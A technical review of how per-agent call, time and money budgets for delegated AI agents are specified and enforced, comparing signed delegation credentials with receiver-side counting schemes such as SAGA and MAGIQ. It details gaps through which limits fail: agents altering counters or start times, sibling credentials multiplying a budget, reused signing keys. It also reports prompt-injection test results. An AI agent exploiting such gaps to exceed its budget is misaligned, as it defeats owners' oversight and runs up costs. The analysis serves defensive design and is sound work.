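# Limits on how often and how long a delegated AI agent may act, and how they are enforced

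## What a per-agent budget is and what enforcing one requires

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions, such as calls to other programs or messages to other agents, to carry out a task. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes the process as a loop in which the model reads its context and proposes an action, other software executes the action, and the result joins the context for the next round. Nobody fixes the number of rounds beforehand. An agent that gets a poor answer from a search service can call it again, and permission to use the service does not by itself limit how often. Microsoft's developer tutorial *Rate Limiting* gives the example of an agent with the right permissions that calls a search service 10,000 times in a loop.

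A person who delegates a task to an agent also gives it some authority, and the agent often passes part of the task to another agent, called a sub-agent. The review *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes identity binding, which establishes who acts on whose behalf, from delegation, which limits the authority each agent receives. An agent identity here is a name and key that other systems use to recognise one agent and link it to its owner. A per-agent budget is a set of limits that the owner attaches to that identity.

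Agent identities are still new in practice. In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST was still asking the public what information an agent's identity should contain and whether it should be permanent or last only for a task, in a draft titled *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). By October Microsoft had announced agent identities separate from those of the people using them, and permissions that shrink or expire as a task changes or ends, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions* (2026).

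The example used throughout is a researcher who asks an agent, the research coordinator, to survey a body of literature. Some of the databases it needs charge for each call. The researcher gives the coordinator 100 paid calls and 60 minutes, and lets it bring in sub-agents to search or translate.

### Kinds of limit and what they count

A rate limit caps actions per unit of time, such as two calls a minute. A quota caps the total number of actions. A time budget is how long an agent may stay active on a task, and the deadline is when that time runs out. The coordinator therefore has a quota of 100 and a time budget of 60 minutes, but so far no rate limit. Web engineers often use "quota" differently. *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026), a draft internet standard, defines a quota as what a client may consume within a time window, which is a rate limit in the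 terms used here.

None of the three limits can replace the others. With only a quota, the coordinator could send all 100 calls in the first ten seconds and overload a database. With only a time budget, it could spend any amount of money within the hour. With only a rate limit, it could keep running at a modest pace for weeks.

Calls are the easiest unit to count, but designers have chosen many others. In *MAGIQ* (2026), a research design for governing groups of agents, owners set how many times one agent may connect to another, and a central registry keeps a counter for each pair. A connection can carry many messages, so this limit does not cap the number of messages. Model tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes and that providers bill for, are also common. *AESP* (2026), a protocol for agents that make payments, counts money. Its policy engine checks the size of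 each payment and the time of day, then the rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals. Polli and colleagues also provide for counting bytes and simultaneous requests. Muruaga's budget has six ceilings, including compute cost, delegation depth and the number of irreversible effects.

The unit of a budget determines what it protects the owner from. A hundred calls to a database cost $1 at one cent a call but $200 at two dollars a call, so an owner who worries about the bill would do better to count money. Calls are easier to count, because the enforcement software knows before a call goes out that it counts as one, while the price of an action may be known only afterwards. *AESP* deals with this by including outstanding reservations in the totals. These are sums set aside before an action and settled once its result is known.

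### A budget that a machine can check

For software to apply a limit, the limit needs five parts: a subject (whose actions count), a unit, a ceiling, a period and an action to take at the limit. In a generic notation the coordinator's budget looks like this:

```yaml
subject: research-coordinator
limits:
  - unit: paid_call
    ceiling: 100
    period: whole_task
    at_limit: refuse_call
  - unit: second
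    ceiling: 3600
    period: whole_task
    at_limit: refuse_all_actions
```

The ceiling stays fixed as the agent acts, but each paid call reduces the running balance, which is the amount still unspent. After 37 paid calls, the ceiling is still 100 and the running balance is 63. The policy file holds only the ceiling, so another component has to track the balance.

A small ambiguity in any part of a budget can change the limit a great deal. For example, Microsoft's documentation for its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit gives two different periods for the setting max_tool_calls. The tutorial presents it as a lifetime cap on everything an agent does, while the draft specification, *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), defines it as a maximum per request. If the coordinator's task takes 20 requests, a value of 5 allows five calls in total under the tutorial's definition and up to 100 under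 the specification's.

The unit raises a similar problem, because a failed call may or may not use up part of the budget. Polli and colleagues leave that decision to whoever runs the server. The subject is also unclear, since the policy above does not specify whether a sub-agent's calls count against the coordinator. Microsoft (2026) points out that ten agents can each stay within their own budgets while together spending more than the workflow should cost.

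A sample rule in Microsoft's *Policy Engine*, another tutorial for the toolkit, denies a call when tool_call_count is greater than 5. The rule first stops an agent at the sixth call if the count includes the call under review, or at the seventh if it includes only completed calls. The toolkit also offers an "audit" action, which logs calls over the limit but still permits them.

### Fixed windows and token buckets

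Suppose the researcher adds a rate limit to limit the load on the databases. The simplest method is the fixed window, in which a counter resets to zero at the start of each clock minute and the system refuses calls once the counter reaches the ceiling. With a ceiling of ten, the coordinator can make ten calls at 12:00:59 and ten more at 12:01:00. The database then receives 20 calls within a second or two, even though neither minute exceeds the ceiling.

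Longer windows make the problem worse. Polli and colleagues warn that a client may, by chance or on purpose, use most of a long window's allowance in a much shorter time. They suggest pairing a long window with a short one, for example 1,000 requests a day with 100 a minute.

A token bucket avoids the boundary. It holds up to a fixed number of tokens, which are permits to act and are unrelated to model tokens. Each call removes one permit, and new permits arrive at a steady rate until the bucket is full. When the bucket is empty, the system refuses the call. In Microsoft's example, the bucket holds three permits and gains one a second, so three calls pass immediately and a fourth has to wait a second.

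Give the coordinator a bucket that holds five permits and gains two a minute. It can make five calls at once and after that one every 30 seconds. If the bucket starts full, the most calls it can admit in *t* minutes is

5 + 2*t*

which comes to seven in the first minute and 125 in an hour. That is 25 more than the researcher agreed to pay for, so the rate limit does not replace the quota. At full speed the coordinator would reach its 100th call after 47.5 minutes, and from then on the quota would refuse calls that the bucket would have let through.

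The researcher could instead slow the refill to about 1.58 permits a minute, which brings the hourly maximum just under 100. But this keeps the total under 100 only if the task ends within an hour, since the bucket keeps refilling for as long as the agent runs. It also penalises an agent that begins by reading. After half an hour without a paid call, the bucket still holds only five permits, so the coordinator can make at most 52 calls in the remaining half hour. Microsoft's advice to use a total cap as a safety net and a bucket to smooth the flow is therefore sound.

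A policy that gives only a number and a period does not specify how to enforce the limit. A Microsoft blog post on the toolkit shows a rule that limits web requests to "100/minute". Under a fixed window, that rule could admit 200 requests within seconds. A bucket that holds 100 permits and refills at 100 a minute could also admit 200, but only over a full minute.

### Declaring a limit and enforcing it

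A limit written in a policy file has no effect unless code enforces it. Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* (2026) reported that Microsoft released the Agent Governance Toolkit in April 2026 as a set of seven packages, one of which intercepts every agent action before execution. According to Microsoft's tutorial, however, the toolkit's max_tool_calls setting "is metadata that your application reads and enforces". A limit of 3 therefore does not prevent a fourth call unless the developer writes a loop that reads the limit, counts each call and stops when the count reaches it.

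The max_tool_calls setting has no effect in one layer of the toolkit, but the draft specification makes it binding in another. Adapters, which connect the toolkit to particular agent frameworks, must deny a call once the count has reached max_tool_calls. Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit* documents an integration in which the software counts calls to each tool automatically, and a sample policy lets an agent send email only while the count is below five.

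The toolkit's newer policy layer moves the counting back out to the host, the program that runs the agent. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, in public preview, describes a component that retains nothing between decisions. For each decision, the host supplies a full snapshot and carries out the verdict. According to Microsoft's announcement, the snapshot must include prior tool calls. This design makes decisions easy to reproduce, but if the host reports 12 calls when the agent has made 100, the component will decide as if there had been only 12.

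Under the Agent OS specification, a missing call count can disable a quota. The specification requires the engine to deny an action when an error occurs, but it does not treat a missing field as an error; the condition evaluates to false. In the strict production policy that Microsoft offers as a model, a web search that arrives without a call count would therefore not trigger the rule on call counts. If no other denial applied, the search would reach a lower rule that logs and permits every tool call.

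How often developers make these mistakes is unknown. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit* lists 68 conformance tests for the policy engine, but these check code against its specification and cannot show whether a particular application supplies the count or acts on the engine's decision. The draft web standard likewise leaves enforcement to other code, in this case the server's. Its header fields show a client how much of its allowance remains, but Polli and colleagues state that this does not stop the client from sending more requests.

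### What enforcement needs

Enforcement requires an identity to charge, a counter or clock that the agent cannot alter, and a point that can refuse.

An agent needs a distinct identity for its calls to be counted against its own budget. Microsoft describes systems in which five agents share one API key, the secret string a service uses to identify a customer. The service can cap the five agents' combined calls, but it cannot determine whether the coordinator has made 100 calls or 20. A per-agent budget also fails if an agent can obtain new identities at will, because each would come with an unused budget. NIST's question about identities that last only for a task therefore matters for quotas, because calls made under a temporary identity have to be counted against something more durable, such as the task or the owner.

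The agent must not be able to alter the counter that tracks its usage. Microsoft warns that an agent under an attacker's control could change the data behind a policy decision when the adapter shares a process with it. It says high-security systems should evaluate policy in a separate process or sign the data. The clock must also be outside the agent's control, since an agent that reports its own start time can extend its deadline. Muruaga has the infrastructure set all the limits at the start of a session and track usage against them, and the agent cannot renegotiate them.

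The third requirement is an enforcement point, a component that can refuse an action when a limit is reached. It has to act before the call goes out, because a count read afterwards can't recover money already spent. An instruction in the prompt to stop after 100 calls does not qualify, because the model may ignore it. Microsoft also notes that such instructions share a stream with retrieved documents and other text that an attacker may control. Checking every call need not add much delay. Muruaga measured 0.24 milliseconds at the 99th percentile on an idle machine, though he was testing his own system, and his main experiments concern stolen data and hijacked actions rather than overspent budgets.

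Designers agree on most of this but differ on where to record and enforce the limits. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) and *AIP* (2026), an agent carries the limits on its authority in a signed credential that other services can verify. Another approach relies on the agent being contacted, or the registry that introduces the two agents, to count contacts and refuse a caller that has used up its allowance. Other designs send every call through a gateway, which tracks the remaining budget and can refuse a call before it reaches a tool. An agent can also manage its own budget if its prompts include the amount remaining, although *Agent Contracts* (2026) pairs such prompts with an external monitor that halts the agent if it exceeds its budget.

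## The view that the limit belongs in a signed credential

A credential is a signed statement of what its holder may do. In this approach, the researcher's system writes the coordinator's limits into a credential and signs it with a private key. The coordinator presents the credential with every call, and any service with the matching public key can confirm that nobody has altered the limits.

A signed credential is most useful when the agents and services belong to different organisations. Suppose a university owns one of the databases and a company runs the translation sub-agent, and neither has an account for the coordinator. Under OAuth, the most widely used framework for giving one program limited access to another, an agent must ask a central server for a new credential each time it passes on part of its authority. Niyikiza (2026) objects in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic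 Delegation Chains* that every hand-off then depends on that server being available. With a signed credential, the coordinator can write the narrower version itself, and the university can check it on its own machines.

A credential can also expire without anyone sending a message. If it expires at 13:00, every service refuses it after that time, within the clock tolerance each one allows, even if the researcher is offline. A revocation message would have to reach every service that might accept the credential.

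But the owner cannot easily withdraw a credential early. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026), a proposal without measurements, describes revocation as extremely hard or even impossible when services check credentials entirely offline. One of its remedies is to issue credentials that last about five minutes and make agents renew them. A researcher who cancels a one-hour task after ten minutes would then wait at most five minutes for it to stop, rather than 50. However, the coordinator would have to contact the issuer 11 times to work for the full hour. Subramanian and Sengupta think an online check is worth the delay in most cases, but it gives up part of the original advantage.

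### Attenuation

Niyikiza argues that agents now tend to pass their authority unchanged to every sub-agent they use. Attenuation is the rule that a delegated credential can be no broader than its parent. Niyikiza's draft traces the rule to capability systems, in which a program holds unforgeable permissions for specific operations and can narrow them before passing them on, but cannot widen them. Macaroons, a credential format published in 2014, applied the rule by letting a holder add restrictions before passing a credential on. *AIP* points out that services check macaroons with a shared secret, so any service that can verify one can also forge one. Biscuit, which builds on macaroons, expresses the restrictions as logical rules and uses public-key signatures, so a service can verify a credential without being able to create one.

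### The Agent Identity Protocol

The Agent Identity Protocol uses Biscuit for chains of delegation. *AIP* works through an example much like the research coordinator's, which looks like this in outline:

```
Block 0, signed by the user's system
  tools: search, email    budget: 500 cents
  max_depth: 3            expires: in 30 minutes

Block 1, signed by the coordinating agent
  tools: search           budget: 100 cents
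  context: "research query: climate policy trends"
```

The coordinating agent appends the second block when it delegates to a specialist at another organisation. The specialist then sends the whole chain to a search service along with its call. The service looks up the public key of the user's system, verifies both signatures and checks that the second block does not widen the first. The protocol's simplest policy format has four standard checks:

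- **Tool:** the requested tool is on the permitted list.
- **Budget:** the budget declared in the credential is no larger than the ceiling.
- **Depth:** the chain has no more delegations than the maximum.
- **Time:** the credential has not expired.

The budget check does not limit total spending, because it covers only the figures written in the credential, which do not change when the specialist spends money. *AIP* defines budgets as "per-token authorization ceilings, not running balances" and makes the runtime, the software that runs the agents, responsible for tracking total spending. If each search costs three cents, 100 cents pays for 33 searches, but the specialist can make a 34th because its credential still shows 100 cents and passes all four checks.

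After finishing the work, the specialist may append a completion block that records the cost for auditors. By default, the specialist reports the cost itself.

In the protocol's security tests, the reference code rejected all 600 attacks of six kinds, including forged and expired credentials. A plain signed credential without a delegation chain missed two of the six kinds: delegating too deeply and delegating without stating a purpose. The code also rejected 100 attempts to widen a credential, for example by raising its budget or extending its expiry. The tests covered authority but not total spending, and no attack used a series of individually valid calls that together exceeded a budget.

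The checks add little delay. In ten runs with a live language model, the protocol added an average of 2.35 milliseconds to tasks that took about 2.75 seconds. All ten runs were on a single machine, so they do not show how the protocol performs across a real network.

### AgentCap

In *AGENTCAP*, Suresh and Gao (2026) combine a signed credential with a counter. Their research system, AgentCap, grants authority separately for each request. The agent proposes a call and states its purpose, and a policy engine checks the request against the developer's rules. If the request passes, the engine signs a credential for one action on one resource. The credential names the agent and session and includes an expiry time and a call budget (the number of calls allowed). In a sample banking policy, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call.

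An agent can delegate its credential to another agent in the same session. If the parent has call budget *b*, expiry *e* and remaining delegation depth *d*, the child's values must satisfy

*b′* ≤ *b*,  *e′* ≤ *e*,  *d′* < *d*

The action and resource stay the same at every hand-off. The depth has to shrink each time, so a credential with a remaining depth of 3 allows at most three more hand-offs in a row. The budget and expiry do not have to shrink, so a parent with 100 calls can give a child 100 calls.

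Because the signed fields never change, AgentCap sends each call through a gateway that also checks current information: whether the credential has any calls left, whether anyone has revoked it, and whether the agent presenting it is the one it names. These checks allow AgentCap to refuse call 101.

In Suresh and Gao's design, the gateway compares each child with a snapshot of its parent's constraints from the time of delegation. They describe no step that deducts a child's calls from its parent's balance. Suppose the coordinator has already made 90 of its 100 calls. The rule's *b* is the initial budget, so on a literal reading the coordinator could still give a sub-agent 100 calls. If the snapshot instead recorded the remaining balance, the sub-agent could receive at most ten, but a second sub-agent created a moment later could also receive ten.

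The main experiments test a different threat, prompt injection, in which text planted in a document or message directs an agent to do something its user did not request. Suresh and Gao ran two OpenAI models with and without AgentCap on two sets of test tasks: AgentDojo, which has 949 attacked cases in banking, travel, Slack and office work, and InjecAgent, which has 1,054. The AgentDojo policies came from descriptions of the tools and user tasks, and Suresh and Gao froze them before the runs.

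| Test set and model | Attacks that succeeded, without → with AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack, without → with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0.00% | 75.68% → 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0.00% | 72.96% → 65.37% |

AgentCap stopped most attacks, though on InjecAgent it also kept the agents from completing some legitimate tasks. Without an attack, task completion fell by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points across the four settings. Suresh and Gao ran each setting only once, so small differences such as the rise from 73.61% to 74.88% may be chance.

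These results provide little evidence about call budgets, since an attacker may need only one call to redirect a payment. A smaller but more relevant test used a scenario with three malicious calls. AgentCap blocked all three, while a baseline with only a lifetime and a call budget allowed eight calls before the budget ran out. A budget can limit the damage, but it cannot distinguish the researcher's calls from an attacker's.

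Two other scenarios tested delegation, and AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to expand delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. Suresh and Gao report no test that adds up the calls made by several children of one parent.

### Five valid credentials and 500 calls

The main objection to this approach is that attenuation does not limit the total number of calls. Suppose the coordinator has a credential for 100 calls and gives each of five sub-agents a credential for 100. The attenuation rule permits this because no child credential has a higher limit than its parent. If each sub-agent makes 100 calls, every signature verifies and every sub-agent stays within its limit, but the researcher pays for 500 calls. Delegating also does not reduce the coordinator's own allowance, so the total could reach 600.

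A depth limit does not prevent this, because it restricts the length of a chain and not the number of sub-agents at each level. If every agent delegates to *f* others, down to depth *d*, their credentials together permit

100 × (1 + *f* + *f*² + … + *f*ᵈ)

calls. With five sub-agents per agent and a depth of 3, which is the Agent Identity Protocol's default maximum, that comes to 15,600 calls from an original limit of 100.

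Giving each child a smaller budget is not enough either. In an example from Subramanian and Sengupta, a traveller gives $5,000 for a trip to a coordinating agent, which gives a flight agent $1,500. Other agents handle hotels, restaurants and local transport. If all four received $1,500, each grant would be below $5,000, but together they would total $6,000. Dividing the parent's budget into exclusive shares would avoid this problem, but the attenuation rule does not require it.

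This happens because Niyikiza specifies that services verify each call against a single path from the original credential to the one presented. The path shows that the third sub-agent received its authority from the coordinator, but not that four other sub-agents did too. The same problem can arise without sub-agents. If the coordinator presents its credential to two databases that each keep their own count, it can make 100 calls to each.

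Signing a new credential with a lower balance after every call would not enforce the limit by itself, because the agent could keep the old copy and present that instead. To reject the old copy, every service that accepts the credential would need a record of which copy was the latest.

Expiry avoids the difficulty because services can agree on the time without sharing a record. If five credentials expire at 13:00, five services can each use their own clocks to refuse them after that. A service can also easily check permitted tools and delegation depth, because these depend only on the credential and the current call, while a quota depends on all the other calls as well.

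Supporters of signed credentials largely accept this point. They reply that a credential should establish what an agent may do and that other software should do the counting. *AIP* assigns total spending to the runtime, and Niyikiza lists rate limiting among the controls that deployments need alongside credentials. This division of work is reasonable, because the counting software still needs a record of whose calls to count and what ceiling to apply, and a signed credential provides both in a form that the agent cannot alter. Even a service that counts only its own calls can use the credential to limit each sub-agent to 100 calls there.

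The reply is less convincing when several organisations are involved, because it is unclear whose runtime should count. The researcher's software can monitor the coordinator's calls, but the translation sub-agent contacts the databases from another company's machines. To enforce one total, both organisations would have to report to a shared counter or send their calls through it. Services could then no longer decide entirely offline, which was the main reason to put the limit in a credential. In AgentCap, Suresh and Gao leave delegation across independently run agents and servers to future work.

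### Where the Internet-Drafts stand

Several authors have proposed standards for delegated credentials to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Their proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents that expire after six months unless updated. Neither Niyikiza's draft nor the main proposal for adapting transaction tokens to agents defines a call count that decreases with use.

Niyikiza's current version dates from 15 June 2026 and expires on 17 December. It is an individual submission that no IETF working group has adopted. Its credentials list the tools an agent may use and the arguments it may give them. In one example, the original credential lasts an hour and permits two tools. Two minutes later, its holder creates a child credential that lasts 30 minutes and permits only one of the tools, and only on a single file.

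Another example restricts the "limit" argument of a search tool to at most 100. This cap applies to each search separately, so the agent can still run any number of searches. Niyikiza says that the credentials do not restrict how many times an agent makes a permitted call.

The draft requires each call to carry a freshly signed proof that the caller holds the right key. For irreversible actions such as payments, services must also record which proofs they have accepted, so that an attacker cannot submit the same payment twice. A service could use these records to count calls, but the draft does not define a count or a way for services to share their records. Formal verification of the attenuation rules is still in progress, so the claim that a child can never exceed its parent has not yet been proven.

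The draft *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also lets one program delegate part of its authority without contacting the central server each time. Asor (2026) intends another draft, *Agent Delegation Chain*, to converge with Niyikiza's proposal.

Transaction tokens, by contrast, are short-lived credentials that carry information about a user and a request between services within one trusted domain, such as a company's internal network. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes the basic format, which an IETF working group is developing. The extension for agents, described in *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026), has less official standing because it is an individual, informational draft. Raut posted three versions in April and May 2026, and the latest expires on 23 November.

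In Raut's design, a central service replaces the credential whenever one agent hands work to another. The new credential identifies the current and original agents and records the number of hand-offs. That number does not limit calls, since an agent can make 1,000 calls without handing anything over. It also does not show how many sub-agents there are, because five that receive work directly from the coordinator are all one hand-off away. Organisations may add their own fields to the credential, including a call ceiling. The central service would still have no record of how much of the ceiling an agent had used unless the services receiving the calls reported them.

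## The view that the other agent should count the messages

A signed credential can state a limit, but some other component has to count the messages. The agent that receives the requests is well placed to do this, because it receives every message a caller sends it and can refuse the next one without inspecting the caller's code, prompts or language model. Suppose a company runs the translation agent that the research coordinator contacts. The company can't install a monitor on the researcher's machine, but it can have its own agent stop answering after ten requests.

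A limit of this kind mainly protects the company receiving the messages, which does not know whether a stranger's agent is stuck in a loop or under an attacker's control. Each request it answers uses computing time and exposes its agent to more outside text. In *SAGA*, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) describe a system that lets owners limit such contact. They argue that a cap on interactions also contains attacks that spread between agents, although their experiments do not measure that spread.

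### SAGA's contact policy

SAGA relies on a central registry. An owner registers first, and an outside identity service confirms that the owner is human. The owner then registers each agent. Agents cannot register themselves, so a copy of an agent has to work under the original's identity. For each agent, the owner uploads a contact policy, which lists who may contact it, and a batch of one-time keys that each let a caller open contact once.

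Every rule in the policy pairs a pattern with a budget. An example from Syros and colleagues, with the notation simplified:

```
alice@company.com:calendar_agent     15
*@company.com:calendar_agent         10
*@company.com:*                      25
bob@mail.com:*                      100
```

The part before the colon names the owner and the part after it names the agent. An asterisk matches any text. Alice's calendar agent matches the first three rules. The registry applies the most specific one, so the agent can receive 15 keys. Any other calendar agent at the company can receive 10, even though the broader third rule would allow 25. If a caller matches no rule, its budget is −1, which distinguishes it from a caller that has used up its keys. An owner can also block a particular agent by adding a rule for it with a budget of −1.

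The registry keeps a separate counter for each pair of agents, so the budgets limit individual callers and not the whole group that matches a pattern. If 20 agents at the company match the third rule, each can receive 25 keys, for a total of 500. The only limit on the group is the number of keys the owner has uploaded. With 100 keys in stock, four of those agents could take them all, and the registry would then have to refuse Alice's calendar agent even if it had never made a request. An owner who uses broad patterns has to watch the stock of keys as well as the budgets.

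### From a one-time key to a request limit

The numbers in the contact policy count keys, and each key can lead to several requests. The exchange works as follows:

1. The calling agent asks the registry for permission to contact the receiving agent.
2. The registry finds the matching rule and checks that the caller has keys left. It then hands over one key, along with the receiving agent's network address, and reduces the caller's balance by one.
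3. The caller presents the key to the receiving agent. Each agent combines its own secret key with the other's public key, and both arrive at the same shared secret.
4. The receiving agent creates a credential and encrypts it with that secret. The credential contains an issue time, an expiry time, the caller's public key and a maximum number of requests, which Syros and colleagues call Q_max.
5. The caller attaches the credential to every request. The receiving agent checks that it issued the credential to this caller, that the credential has not expired and that some requests remain.

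When the credential runs out, the caller returns to the registry for another key. The registry does not handle the messages between the two agents.

If Q_max is ten, Alice's calendar agent can make at most

15 keys × 10 requests = 150 requests

before it needs its owner's counterpart to upload a larger budget. It may get fewer, because a credential can expire with requests still on it. If every credential expired after four requests, the 15 keys would allow only 60.

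Like the designs in the previous section, SAGA puts a ceiling in a credential, but only the agent that issued the credential accepts it. The caller therefore can't present the same credential to two services that keep separate counts, and the receiving agent always has an up-to-date count of how much of the ceiling remains. However, SAGA limits only incoming contact. The researcher's policy can restrict who contacts the coordinator, but not how many other agents the coordinator contacts.

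### Choosing Q_max

A larger Q_max means fewer requests to the registry, while a smaller one reduces what an attacker can do after taking over an agent. The attacker can use any credential the agent already holds. A Q_max of ten allows at most ten requests to each agent that issued a credential before the attacker has to ask the registry for a new key, while a Q_max of 1,000 could allow 1,000. The registry hands out one key at a time because the attacker would also get any unused keys the agent held.

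Returning to the registry gives the receiving agent's owner a chance to stop the attack, because the registry refuses new keys to a blocked agent. If nobody notices, the attacker can keep collecting keys until the budget runs out. For Alice's calendar agent, Q_max limits the attacker to ten requests between registry checks, and the contact policy limits the total to 150.

Syros and colleagues tested SAGA with eight attacking agents. The system rejected seven of them, including one with an expired or used-up credential and one with a credential issued to another agent. The eighth held a valid credential, so the receiving agent accepted its requests until the credential ran out. These tests show that the checks work as designed, but they did not measure how quickly an owner would notice an attack, which determines how many of the 150 requests an attacker could make.

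### MAGIQ's four policies

Two of SAGA's designers, Alina Oprea and Cristina Nita-Rotaru, also worked on MAGIQ, which dates from May 2026 and limits both sides of a conversation. For each agent, the owner sets four policies:

- which agents it may contact and which may contact it
- how many sessions it may start or answer
- how many messages it may send in a session
- how long it may stay active on a task, which the agents themselves enforce with a trusted clock.

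A session is a conversation between two agents. It can continue over several network connections, so an agent cannot reset its message count by reconnecting. A message is a complete request or reply, with its purpose, data and context, rather than a network packet. The count does not depend on how much work a message requires.

*MAGIQ* also defines one-to-many sessions, in which a coordinating agent works with several others under one total budget. Each consists of ordinary two-agent sessions, which can run one after another or at the same time.

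The registry enforces the limit on sessions much as it does in SAGA, except that its counter for each pair starts at the smaller of the two owners' budgets. If the researcher allows the coordinator 20 sessions with the translation agent and the company allows 10, the registry permits 10.

### Counting messages with a hash chain

Within a session, MAGIQ counts messages with a hash chain. A hash function turns any input into a short value of fixed length. The value is easy to compute, but it is practically impossible to find an input that produces a given value, because the only way to do so is by guessing.

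For a budget of three messages, the coordinator picks a random starting value *s*₀ and applies the hash function *H* three times:

*s*₁ = *H*(*s*₀),  *s*₂ = *H*(*s*₁),  *s*₃ = *H*(*s*₂)

The coordinator sends *s*₃ to the owner's software, which signs it together with the number 3. The translation agent receives *s*₃ and the signature at the start of the session. After that, the coordinator pays for each message by revealing the value one step further back:

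| Message | Value revealed | Translation agent's check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *s*₂ | *H*(*s*₂) = *s*₃ |
| 2 | *s*₁ | *H*(*s*₁) = *s*₂ |
| 3 | *s*₀ | *H*(*s*₀) = *s*₁ |
| 4 | nothing valid remains | refuse |

A fourth message would need a value whose hash is *s*₀, which the coordinator cannot find. It could try to cheat by preparing a chain of ten steps and asking the owner's software to sign the end as a chain of three. But the translation agent keeps a counter that starts at the signed number, so it would still stop after three messages.

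The opening message, which sets up the session, uses the first unit. It carries both *s*₃ and *s*₂, so a budget of three leaves two units for later messages. An owner who wants the coordinator to send 100 messages after the opening one therefore needs a budget of 101.

The simple chain above has a weakness. A compromised coordinator could use it with the translation agent and then again with a search agent that has not seen any of its values. MAGIQ prevents this by including more information in every step:

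*s*ⱼ = *H*(*s*ⱼ₋₁, *j*, session identifier, counterpart's identity)

If the coordinator presents the chain to the search agent, the search agent puts its own identity into the calculation and gets a different result, so the check fails. The session identifier likewise stops the coordinator from reusing an old chain in a new session with the same agent. The step number *j* lets the counterpart see how far along the chain the sender is.

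The translation agent builds a chain of its own for its replies, and its owner's software signs the end of that chain. Each agent can therefore check the other's budget, and the session ends when either chain runs out. If the researcher allows the coordinator 20 messages in a session and the company allows its agent 12, the effective budget is

min(20, 12) = 12

messages from each agent. With at most ten sessions between them, the coordinator can send the translation agent no more than 120 messages, including the opening message of each session.

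### Why a counter alone is not enough

A translation agent that follows the rules could enforce the same limit with an ordinary counter, but the chain adds evidence that others can check, because only the coordinator can produce the next value. If the translation agent holds *s*₁, it can prove that the coordinator released two units, but it can't claim a third that the coordinator never sent. *MAGIQ* takes the method from a 1996 scheme by Ronald Rivest and Adi Shamir for very small electronic payments, in which revealing a value spends one unit of money.

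The evidence covers the number of messages better than their content. *MAGIQ* claims that anyone can verify which agent sent a message, but after the opening exchange the agents authenticate messages with a shared secret key, so either could forge a message from the other. An outsider would therefore struggle to tell which agent wrote a disputed request, even if the chain established how many messages were sent.

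The owner's signature is also essential, because without it a compromised coordinator could build a chain of any length and present that as its budget. But the signature means that MAGIQ needs the owner's software to be available whenever a session begins, whereas a signed credential of the kind described in the previous section lets the coordinator pass on narrower authority by itself.

### Dividing one total among several agents

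Separate message budgets for each session do not limit the total number of messages, and neither do separate credentials. A single chain shared by all the counterparts would not solve this, because each would need to know which values the others had already received.

MAGIQ instead divides the total into equal chains before the task starts. Suppose the researcher allows 100 messages altogether. The coordinator plans the task, decides which agents it will contact and builds ten chains of ten values. Every counterpart gets at least one chain, and the coordinator can give several to an agent that it expects to need more:

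| Counterpart | Chains | Messages allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Translation agent | 4 | 40 |
| First search agent | 3 | 30 |
| Second search agent | 3 | 30 |
| Total | 10 | 100 |

The coordinator sends the end values of the ten chains to the owner's software, which combines them in a Merkle tree. The software hashes the values in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single value, the root, remains. It signs the root and the length of the chains, so one signature covers all ten chains.

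When the coordinator contacts the translation agent, it sends the signed root, the end value of one of that agent's chains, and a short proof that this value belongs to the tree. The proof consists of the neighbouring hashes along the path to the root, at most four for a tree with ten leaves. The translation agent recomputes the root from the end value and the proof, then compares it with the signed one. It does not need to know which other agents are involved or how many messages they have received.

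When the coordinator sends messages directly to its counterparts, this solves the problem of five valid credentials allowing 500 calls. Each chain works with only one counterpart and the tree contains only ten chains, so the coordinator cannot exceed 100 messages as long as the counterparts check the proofs. The counterparts do not need a shared counter. The signature covers the length of each chain but not the number of chains, so the counterparts rely on the owner's software to put only ten in the tree.

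The drawback is a loss of flexibility. If the second search agent answers the coordinator's question in two messages, the coordinator cannot transfer the other 28 to the translation agent. Shorter chains reduce this waste only if the coordinator keeps some in reserve, but in this version it must assign each chain to a counterpart in advance. That is hard to do for a research task, since the coordinator may learn which languages it needs only after reading the first results.

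*MAGIQ* therefore describes a second version for tasks in which the coordinator chooses its counterparts during the task. The owner's software creates ten one-time signing keys, puts their public halves in the tree and gives the private halves to the coordinator. When the coordinator finds a new counterpart, it builds a chain of ten for that agent and signs the end with one of the keys.

This version depends on the coordinator using each key only once. *MAGIQ* assumes that secure record-keeping prevents reuse, but its attacker model also gives an attacker all the secret keys of a compromised agent. Such an attacker could use the same signing key to approve two different chains, one for each search agent. Both chains would pass every check, and the search agents would notice only if they compared keys. The total of 100 would no longer hold. The owner could avoid this by keeping the signing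 keys in separate hardware that refuses to use a key twice, or by returning to a fixed plan.

### What the counting costs

*MAGIQ* compares the cost of the two systems. The times for registration and messages cover computation only, while the last row adds an estimate of the network delay:

| Cost | SAGA | MAGIQ |
|---|---|---|
| Registering a user, on the user's side | 2.34 ms | 36.2 s |
| Registering an agent, on the user's side | 15.09 ms | 36.0 s |
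| Sending a message, for the agent that starts the session | 1.44 ms | 0.03 ms |
| Handling a message, for the receiving agent | 0.26 ms | 0.03 ms |
| Data exchanged to set up a session | 2.12 KB | 88.65 KB |
| Extra time for a task with two agents | 0.165 s | 0.176 s |

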